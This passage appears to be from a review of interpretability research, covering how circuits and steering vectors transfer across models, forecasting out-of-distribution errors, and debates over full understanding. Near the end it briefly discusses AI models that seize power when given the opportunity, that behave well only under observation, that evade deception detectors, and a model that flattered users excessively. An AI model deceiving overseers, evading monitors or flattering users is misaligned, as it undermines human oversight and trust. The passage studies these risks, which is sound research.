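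A direction transferred from one model can still affect another when it looks quite different from the second model's own direction for the same concept. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) studies emotion vectors in three models that take both images and text. The vectors in one of them, Ministral-3, were almost unrelated to those in the other two. The researchers fitted a map between models on 3,000 ordinary photographs, and the translated vectors then steered the new model towards the intended emotion. This worked for vectors derived from text even though their cosine similarity to the new model's own vectors was only 0.18 to 0.29. Mapping did not help every pair of models, and the other two models' vectors already corresponded without it.

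Part of a direction's effect may be specific to one model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies how a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits, such as a fondness for an animal, even when the text is unrelated to those traits. The researchers extracted directions for ten traits and tested whether steering a model along each direction helped it predict text written by a model with that trait. Steering helped most reliably when the text and the direction came from the same model.

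### The same task in three models

A shared direction is weak evidence that two models reach an answer by the same steps. Xu tested this on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Pythia and OLMo are ordinary "dense" transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Its training data and much of its design are similar to OLMo's.

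The models had four tasks:

- choosing the right name, as in the indirect object task;
- completing "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year;
- giving the next item in a sequence, such as the days of the week;
- recalling which of two people lives in which city.

For each task, Xu grouped heads by where they attend, such as heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name. Xu then mean-ablated each group and compared the change in accuracy with the change from ablating random heads in the same layers. For each model, the table shows the group with the largest drop in accuracy, which Xu treats as the main one, and the size of that drop in percentage points.

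| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Later year | Task-specific heads, −69 | No clear drop | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Task-specific heads, −38 | Task-specific heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Who lives where | Task-specific heads, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

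Xu concludes that the procedure transfers but the circuits do not, because no two of the 12 combinations have the same main group of heads with a similar effect. The last row contradicts that reason, since previous-token heads matter most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowers accuracy by similar amounts. OLMo's drop of 81 points is also hard to interpret because all five heads removed are in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered accuracy by an average of 57.5 points.

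A head's attention pattern was often a poor guide to its effect. In Pythia, removing the five heads that seemed to retrieve the right city raised accuracy by 37 points. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the city. Xu found the group in the table by excluding heads that attend mainly to the first token. This method failed in OLMo, where such heads were part of the real circuit.

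In the name task, the group of heads whose removal lowers accuracy most is not the whole mechanism. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points. Removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered it from 90.4% to 37.6%, and the model then slightly preferred the wrong name on average. So Pythia also depends on the kinds of late heads that dominate in the other two models. The GPT-2 Small circuit that Wang and colleagues described also contains previous-token heads. The models may share many parts and rely on them to different degrees, especially since redundancy makes the effect of removing any one group hard to interpret.

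The same intervention can also have opposite effects in different models. Removing previous-token heads ruined Pythia's performance on names but raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. OLMoE's gain may be less surprising than it looks, because the model often predicted a word that was not a name and could have gained accuracy just by predicting names more often.

Since Xu studied one training run of each model, the differences could come from the seed, the data or the architecture. Xu proposes, as a starting hypothesis, that mixture-of-experts models build many tasks on previous-token heads, as OLMoE seems to in three tasks out of four. In one of those three, the evidence is a drop of 6 points for eight previous-token heads against 5 points for five task-specific heads. Xu names other models, such as Mixtral, on which researchers could refute the hypothesis.

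*Beyond Patching* (2026) found similar relations between tasks in GPT-2 Small and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. When the researchers grouped tasks by how similar their gradients were, the two models gave almost the same groups, with the subject-verb agreement tasks in one and factual recall in another. But a set of nine heads that the method marked as useful for all tasks had no significant causal effect in Pythia. On the tasks where these heads seemed to help, random sets of the same size did as well or better. Noisier gradients in Pythia may partly explain why the heads did not carry over.

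### Concepts, depth and order in code models

Wilam compared two code models of similar size, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust. Programming languages suit this kind of comparison because their grammar provides a fixed list of concepts.

For each concept, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote many pieces of code that contain it but otherwise differ, then found the neurons active in all of them. A second set of prompts used the word "for" in comments, strings or variable names. Neurons that also responded to these prompts were responding to the word rather than the loop, so Wilam removed them and measured the share that remained. If 1,000 neurons respond to every loop and 900 of them also respond to the word alone, the share is 10%.

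The study compares the models in three ways:

- **What:** Concepts with a high share in one model tended to have a high share in the other. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean the same order.
- **Where:** The share peaked at about layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, and at layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Each model's peak was in nearly the same place for both languages.
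- **How:** For six simple Python keywords, including "import" and "break", the number of active neurons jumped in Qwen's layers 2 and 3. DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12, after which the number climbed steadily.

Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for how they organise the computation. A probe or edit tuned to a particular layer of one model would therefore be aimed at the wrong layer of the other.

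The agreement on content concerns only how many neurons are specific to each concept, and Wilam attributes much of the ranking to how ambiguous each keyword is. Two models could agree on the ranking because they have learned the same language, even if they represent a loop differently. A more specific finding did not transfer, as Qwen used strongly overlapping sets of neurons for nine Rust keywords related to types and traits, but DeepSeek showed no such cluster.

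The disagreement on depth also depends on the measure. Wilam counted a neuron as active above the same fixed threshold in both models, although one model's activations may be larger. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every neuron passed the threshold. Probes could distinguish a concept from its bare keyword with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the information is also present outside the layers where the share peaks. Wilam checked the causal role of these neurons only for Python in Qwen. Of the seven concepts tested, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed.

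### How far each finding has been shown to transfer

The table runs from findings that have transferred least to those that have transferred furthest.

| Finding | Widest comparison in which it held | Where it failed or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact location of a head | One trained model | Other seeds (Trott) |
| Depth at which code concepts stand out | Two programming languages in one model | A second code model (Wilam) |
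| Which heads matter most for a task | Two models, on one task of four | Most other comparisons (Xu) |
| Probes and steering vectors, after a linear map | Different sizes in one family | Some reply languages in Gemma 2 (Chen and colleagues) |
| Directions for behaviours, using landmark prompts | Four families | Gemma (Kim and Han) |
| Early formation of previous-token and induction heads | Several sizes, three training pipelines, one mixture-of-experts model | No failure in these studies |
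| Which inputs are related | Language and vision models | Exact distances (You and colleagues) |

The findings that carry over to the most models also give the least detail about a new one. A researcher may know that a new model will have induction heads, but has to run the search again to learn which heads they are and how much a given answer depends on them. This can be quick. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit search that ran on six model families without special tuning and took from one and a half to about six minutes per run.

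Most of these comparisons provide little evidence about new architectures. The language and vision models in the Platonic tests are all transformers, and so are the five families that Kim and Han compared. OLMoE is a fairly easy test of claims about attention heads, since a mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward blocks and leaves attention largely unchanged. It would be a harder test of claims about neurons, such as those Goodfire made after studying a single mixture-of-experts model.

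State space models have no attention heads, so only a description of what induction heads do can carry over to them. That description did carry over, and it helped engineers improve these models. Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text together rather than predicting each token from the ones before it, so there is one less reason to expect induction heads in them.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, usually keep the transformer design but are trained differently. Findings about attention may well carry over to them, but findings about how a model's written reasoning relates to its answer may not. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors from different prompt cues, all meant to make a model's written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reached its answer. The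 vectors shared a direction only in the model whose behaviour responded to steering.

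## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

A few groups have studied models on familiar inputs and then tried to predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar ones, with mixed results.

### Simplified models that stop matching

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them. For example, they can use singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions along which the activations vary most, then keep a few of those directions and discard the rest. If the simplified network still gives the same outputs, studying it instead of the original seems safe.

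Simplifying a network can change its answers on unseen inputs, even if it hardly changes them on familiar ones. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever the sum of two activations is positive. On familiar inputs, the first activation ranges from −10 to 10 and the second only from −0.1 to 0.1. SVD would keep the first and drop the second, and the answers on those inputs would hardly change. But on a new input with activations of 2 and −6, the original network answers "no" and the simplified one answers "yes".

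In a study of small transformers presented at ICML 2024, simplified versions of the models matched the originals closely on familiar inputs but less closely on tests of systematic generalisation. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly. At other times it generalised better than the original, which is just as bad, since an explanation of a model should reproduce its mistakes too.

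One response has been to look for explanations that are stable from the start. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for finding circuits in image classifiers that leaves out components sensitive to changes in the data. When the researchers repeated the search on images that differed from the original collection, the new circuits generally overlapped more with the earlier ones than they did under the ordinary method. On one set of anomalous images, however, both methods gave very variable results.

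### Forecasting which answers will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether a known mechanism helps to forecast a model's errors. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, and changed the prompts for each task in two ways that should not affect the answer:

- choosing the right name in a sentence, with the names written in Chinese or the prompt reworded as a question about a story;
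- judging whether a price falls between two limits, with a different currency symbol or with typing errors;
- naming the country a city is in, with the prompt in another language or with unrepresentative examples;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, with the options labelled Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta or with an extra option that reads "The correct answer is A";
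- following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, with longer passages or a reworded request.

The researchers chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a forecasting method had to rank the right ones above the wrong ones.

Two existing methods served as baselines. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. The other trains a probe on activations from right and wrong answers to familiar prompts.

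Counterfactual simulation, the new method, checks whether the model is still using the mechanism that works on familiar prompts. For the name task, it goes as follows:

1. The researcher starts with an algorithm that earlier work has verified. Here, the model works out whether the name that appears only once came first or second, then outputs the name in that position.
2. Distributed alignment search, run on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, finds the part of the activations that carries this position. In Llama it was a 256-dimensional subspace in layers 9 to 12, at the second appearance of the repeated name.
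3. The researcher runs the model on a new prompt and stores that part of its activations.
4. They copy it into a run on a familiar prompt and leave everything else in that run unchanged.
5. They check whether the answer is now the one the algorithm predicts, and repeat this with other familiar prompts.

The score for the new prompt is the share of these swaps that succeed:

score = swaps that give the predicted answer / all swaps tried

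Suppose the new prompt says that Li Bai and Du Fu, with their names in Chinese characters, were working at the library and that Du Fu decided to give a book to someone. The right answer is Li Bai, the first name. The researcher copies the position signal from this prompt into one where Ruth and Paul were working at the school and Ruth decided to give someone a pen. The model would normally answer "Paul", the second name, but if the copied signal clearly represents "first", it will answer "Ruth". If that happens in 19 of 20 such swaps, the score is 0.95, and the researcher predicts that the model handled the Chinese names correctly. If the model had lost track of the position, the swaps might succeed only about half the time.

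With Chinese names, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.997. A probe at the last token of the prompt scored 0.822 on familiar names but only 0.607 on the Chinese ones. When Huang and colleagues put the same kind of probe where the model represents the position, it scored 0.806. So about half the improvement over the first probe came from probing the right location, and the rest from testing what the activations there do.

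The table gives one change for each task. "Confidence" is the best of the four versions that Huang and colleagues tried.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, written in Chinese | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, new currency symbol | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
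| Cities, unrepresentative examples | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, extra option | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUROC was 13.84% above earlier baselines. Confidence did better on the longer Harry Potter passages, at 0.931 against 0.860 for counterfactual simulation.

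The advantage was small on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from abstract algebra to international law. There is no known common algorithm for answering questions across these subjects, so the researchers could test only how the model selects an option once it has an answer. On ordinary MMLU questions, the method scored 0.785, slightly worse than confidence at 0.810. The method's value seems to depend on how much researchers know about the mechanism.

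The value of counterfactual simulation also depends on how unusual the input is. In one version of the city task, the prompt gives two example cities from the same country before asking about a city elsewhere. With Vietnamese examples, the model was 89% accurate, and counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score performed almost equally well (0.932 and 0.933). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

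These results are good evidence that the mechanisms remain informative on new prompts, but weaker evidence that the method is practical. For the name task, Huang and colleagues allow the predicted position to come from either the model's own answer or the prompt. Anyone who reads it from the prompt has already solved the problem and could mark the answer directly. The method also requires running the model many times for each prediction, although, unlike a probe, it needs no examples of wrong answers.

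Value probing, an alternative that needs less compute, trains a classifier to read the position from the same activations and uses the classifier's confidence as the forecast. It usually did worse. With Chinese names it scored 0.611, hardly better than the ordinary probe.

In general, the better a set of activations let the researchers control the model's answers on familiar prompts, the better it predicted errors. But some activations in early layers gave nearly perfect control and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. To predict errors, a researcher therefore has to find a step at which the model fails.

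Circuits can also predict errors. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour into fewer connections. The researchers then used the gap between the concentrated circuit's scores for the possible answers to predict the original model's errors. Across 11 combinations of task and model, the median AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an ordinary circuit with the same number of connections. Complete ordinary circuits often did better than the concentrated ones, but had up to 500 times as many connections.

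### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. In a string of *n* symbols, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first *j* symbols. A model could learn either of two rules:

- The counting rule accepts a string if o(n) = c(n).
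- The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every *j*, so that no parenthesis closes before one has opened.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get them all right using either rule. The new strings, such as ")(()", satisfied only the counting rule. Li and colleagues scored the models by the nesting rule, so the right response was to reject every new string.

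The models varied in the number of layers (one to three), the number of attention heads, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the random seed and the order of the data. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 always followed the counting rule and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of the unbalanced familiar strings, so the models could not have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

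The researchers forecast a model's rule from where its attention heads attend at the end of a familiar string. They called a position a violation if the closing parentheses up to that point outnumber the opening ones. They called a head "hierarchical" if its attention weights separate violations from other positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both.

There were two main kinds of attention head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the last symbol is one, and to the other positions if it isn't. On the familiar string "()))", both kinds attend to the last two symbols. On the new string ")(()", a violation-detecting head attends to the first symbol and a sign-matching head attends to the other three.

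Models with a hierarchical head usually followed the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. But only 68% of all the models that rejected more than half had a hierarchical head, so predicting from the head missed the others.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out models. The table gives AUROCs for predicting which of these models would follow the nesting rule.

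| Basis of the forecast | Held-out models with familiar training settings | Held-out models with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predicted the rule better than anything inside the models when those settings were familiar. They were almost useless for a new combination of settings, where the attention patterns still gave some information. However, general statistics unrelated to nesting, such as the largest attention weight, predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. The internal evidence was therefore useful for forecasting, but the researchers' interpretation of it made the forecasts easier to understand without making them more accurate.

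### Patterns that suppress the rule they predict

Li and colleagues then tested whether the attention patterns cause the models to follow the nesting rule. They forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols and measured accuracy on the new strings. Accuracy fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if those heads help to apply the rule, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads therefore interfere with the nesting rule, even though models that contain them are more likely to follow it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern of results.

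This result depends on how one classifies the heads. Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on new strings for the ablation, but by their behaviour on familiar strings for the forecasts. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. When the researchers classified heads by familiar strings, ablating either kind tended to lower accuracy. The head types identified on new strings were also associated with the nesting rule, so the suppressing heads do exist, but the forecasts were not based on them alone.

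The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

They found another predictive pattern in 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million parameters each, that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, which were the same word in the training sentences. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", they are different words. The correct question begins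 with "Does", but moving the first auxiliary verb would put "Doesn't" at the start.

All 79 models had the same design and training settings. In 59 of them, at least one early head gave more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary on most familiar sentences. The presence of such a head predicted which models would follow the main-clause rule on new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76, and differences in design or training settings could not explain this result. But ablating these heads changed the models' performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

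### Causes within a model and correlations across models

Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features are the most robust basis for forecasts, but Li and colleagues made forecasts from features that had no measurable effect or even the opposite one. Huang and colleagues were predicting which of one model's answers would be right, though, while Li and colleagues were predicting which rule each of many models had learned.

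Within one model, the training history is fixed and only the input varies. A probe may rely on a shortcut that fails on new prompts, while a variable the model needs to compute the answer is more likely to stay informative. Counterfactual simulation also repeats the intervention on every new prompt, using that prompt's activations, so it doesn't assume that an effect measured on familiar prompts will carry over. The parentheses models show that this assumption can be wrong.

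Training can produce both the attention pattern and the rule without either affecting the other. The pattern then predicts the rule in new models as long as they are trained in a similar way. This fits the results for the parentheses models, where forecasts were less accurate for models trained with a new combination of settings.

Both correlational and causal findings can therefore generalise or fail to generalise, depending on what produces the relationship and whether the new setting preserves it.

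Li and colleagues forecast from a population, so they needed many comparable models whose behaviour on new inputs they could already measure. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a leading commercial model for this purpose. Huang and colleagues needed only one model, but they also needed an account of how it does the task.

Forecasts across a population have since worked on larger networks. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared 48 image classifiers with different designs and training methods. For each class of object, such as dogs, they found the circuit a network uses in different styles of image. Their score is high if the circuit for a class stays similar from one style to another and the circuits for different classes remain distinct:

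score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

If the same-class similarities average 0.75 and the others average 0.30, the score is 0.45. On a benchmark with four image styles and seven classes, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the networks' accuracy on a held-out style. The correlation was 0.58 for centred kernel alignment, which compares activations instead of circuits.

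Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, with enough sampled styles, their ranking will match the true one. The proof assumes that networks with higher accuracy on new styles have higher scores, which is most of what a reader would want to know. They support that assumption with the correlation in the experiments, so the experiments are the main evidence that the method works.

### A predicted illusion

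An explanation can also predict a specific, unexpected failure. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their lengths in characters, so it has to learn these and keep count.

The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace, and represents the line width in a similar way. Some attention heads compare the two to estimate how many characters remain. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the next word to decide whether the word will fit. When the researchers replaced the activations for one count with the average activations for another, the model changed where it broke the line.

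Certain heads attend from one line break to the previous one so that the count starts in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues found that these heads also attend to the characters "@@". In listings of changes to computer code, this marker can appear partway along a line, at a point where it makes sense to start counting. The researchers reasoned that "@@" might therefore disrupt the count in ordinary prose.

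Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into a sentence about aluminium without changing the length of the line. The model's attention heads attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line where it should have. They call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. The effect also appeared when they asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

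To check whether any odd pair of characters would cause the same problem, the researchers inserted 180 pairs in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of those were related to code or other separators. Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to change the prediction more.

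This is better evidence of understanding than another successful ablation, because few people would have guessed from the model's ordinary behaviour that "@@" would affect line breaks. But the explanation did not predict all the disruptive pairs, and the test of 180 pairs used a single sentence. The researchers found the weakness by watching the heads on a wider range of text, which suggests that researchers who study a mechanism only on its own task can miss the inputs that break it.

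A geometric description may also hold only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an idealised helix explained 69% of the variation in a model's representation of character counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. Additional training to follow the helix raised these figures to 93% and 34%, but the fit still fell sharply outside the range used in training.

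### Falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standards that interpretability should meet before people use it to evaluate models. A claim is falsifiable if a test or intervention could show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in other runs and after small disturbances. It is predictive if it specifies what will happen under untested conditions.

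They illustrate the need for prediction with a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word in Spanish could represent "doctor" or "male", and the model would be biased only if it represents "doctor". Testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor can show which concept the neuron represents, while repeating the analysis on the same data cannot.

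Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. The table includes concept bottleneck models, which are networks that base their output on concepts chosen by experts.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
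| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The standards are useful, but these grades are too broad. The parentheses study made successful predictions from attention patterns, and would have failed if the hierarchical heads had been equally common in models that follow the counting rule. Probes get a clear "yes" for reproducibility, although many stop working when the prompts are reworded. It makes more sense to grade individual claims than methods. For instance, the claim about "@@" is falsifiable and predictive, but researchers would have to look for the same illusion in other models to learn how widely it holds.

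### Harder problems

Most of these forecasts concern tasks simple enough for researchers to write down the correct algorithm. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a competition that Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) announced in July, uses olympiad mathematics instead. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They have to predict from the model's internal workings whether the model will still answer correctly after the change. The final test uses 30 problems that the organisers have kept private.

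The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on the last token of the problem was 58% accurate, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was 69% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, and the margins of error are about 8 and 10 percentage points, so the probe's result is hard to distinguish from chance. Predicting whether a model's current answer is right seems easier. *LLM Microscope* (2025) did this with about 75% accuracy from activations at the first token of the answer alone.

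AI agents are even harder to predict. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, while an agent's errors can build up over many steps. Each action also changes what the agent sees next, so a researcher may have to predict the inputs that lead to a late failure before predicting the failure itself.

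## Whether reliable tools are enough without full understanding

Nobody can write down the correct algorithm for most of what a large model does. Researchers therefore disagree about whether to keep trying to fully explain how networks work or to settle for tools that pass practical tests.

### Whether a large model has an explanation people can grasp

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that a full account of how an advanced model works is probably out of reach. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could work just as well. They compare the problem to asking drivers why they chose one parking space over the next. Often no one could give a reason, because many small influences went into the choice. They also expect any summary to leave out the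 rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

An explanation doesn't have to replace the thing it explains, so the argument from size is weaker than it seems. A page of text can explain how a search engine ranks websites without containing the index. Rare cases are a more serious problem. In the arithmetic study of Llama3-8B, it took thousands of neurons with narrow rules to account for each operation, and any short summary of them would leave some out.

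Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past failures of interpretability methods. In one 2021 study, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT shared a clear pattern, but a different dataset gave a different pattern for the same neuron. Saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing individual circuits. But this approach uses the same kinds of probes and steering directions that often fail on new inputs, so it needs the same tests.

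Potts is more optimistic. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that this advantage is smaller than it sounds, because researchers already know every parameter and can repeat any run exactly, but have not learned from this what the network is doing at a higher level.

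Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hope that people can bridge this gap as a conjecture. A model may use concepts that people lack. People could learn some of these with effort and good teaching, but others might be "alien concepts", which no explanation could convey. The strong principle of explanatory optimism holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system like this, while the weak principle holds only that they can understand most of it. Both apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

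They give an analogy but no argument that either principle is true. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps, then, any mind that can explain things in general can understand any other such mind, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The analogy has a gap, because simulating something doesn't require understanding it. A person could carry out every multiplication in a network by hand and learn nothing about why it gave its answer.

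The weak principle is the one the field needs, and whether it holds depends on how one measures "most" of a model's behaviour. An account that covers 99% of the model's answers, weighted by how often they occur, explains most of its behaviour, but the missing 1% could contain all the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

### Explaining after the fact

Segerie complains in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that the field mostly explains what people have already discovered. The complaint rests partly on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to generalise. Researchers saw this happen before they examined the networks' internals to find out why. Similarly, people can measure models' performance during training and see that they abruptly learn to copy repeated text. Studying the models' internals also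 showed that induction heads appear at the same time.

Some counterexamples now exist. Researchers predicted that "@@" would disrupt line breaks before they tested it, and Huang and colleagues forecast errors on unfamiliar prompts. But these predictions concern new inputs to an existing model, and Segerie also asked about systems that nobody has built yet, for which there is much less evidence. Trott's curve for the appearance of previous-token heads might have served as a forecast about new systems, but Trott fitted it after all the models existed.

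Segerie doubts that lists of features will reveal dangerous models. A feature for guns might belong to a model that would help with a shooting or to one that recognises weapons in photographs. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory-cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Researchers would find no such plan, yet the model might form one when the opportunity came. If Hubinger is right, reading a model's current thoughts will not be enough, however accurately researchers do it. They would need a deeper understanding of how it forms plans.

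On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its replies, worked out the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals played any part. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing for now, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

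Potts is more confident about improvements to the models themselves. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way of tracing an image classifier's decisions and used it to find a design with state-of-the-art accuracy. But Potts counts almost any analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. That makes it easy to show that the field is useful, but doing so provides little evidence about whether circuits or sparse autoencoders are useful.

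### The case for deeper understanding

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wants a check-up for AI models that works like a medical scan. Developers would scan a model for many problems at once, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, treat what they found, and scan again. Anthropic aims for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's main reason is that behaviour is poor evidence of whether a model is deceptive, since a deceptive model would behave well under observation. He compares relying on behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

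A scan of this kind would not require full understanding. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the MRI analogy supports their own approach, because real MRI scans show which areas of the brain are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron.

Leo Gao's aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is to understand networks fully. Gao compares present methods to debugging a program by printing a few values on each run. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, often reveals at once that the programmer had made several wrong assumptions. Similarly, seeing a model's mechanism could distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, and so show, for example, whether the model is scheming.

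Gao's other reason is that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. People who know why a safety method works can judge which changes are likely to break it. Without that understanding, they are like someone who fixed a program by changing settings at random until the bug disappeared, and who can't tell when it will return.

Gao acknowledges that the field is far from this goal. One strict test replaces a model's activations with values simulated from the explanation, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao sees rapid progress on the weaker tests. The circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. Gao's group has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity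 with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the group trained new models to have few connections, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing model. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao hopes the approach will lead to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the small model that OpenAI released in 2018, and then help with larger models.

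One reply to the essay is that full understanding is impossible even for a single question about a model. To be certain of the answer, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which requires knowing everything else in the network. This problem arises in practice when backup components become active after an ablation. On this view, if researchers settle for less than certainty, it is unclear how their work differs from the pragmatic kind.

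Another reply in favour of seeking full understanding is that simple signals become less reliable with use. When developers select or train models to score well on a deception detector, they also reward models that evade it. A researcher who understands why the detector stopped working has a better chance of correcting the underlying problem.

### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

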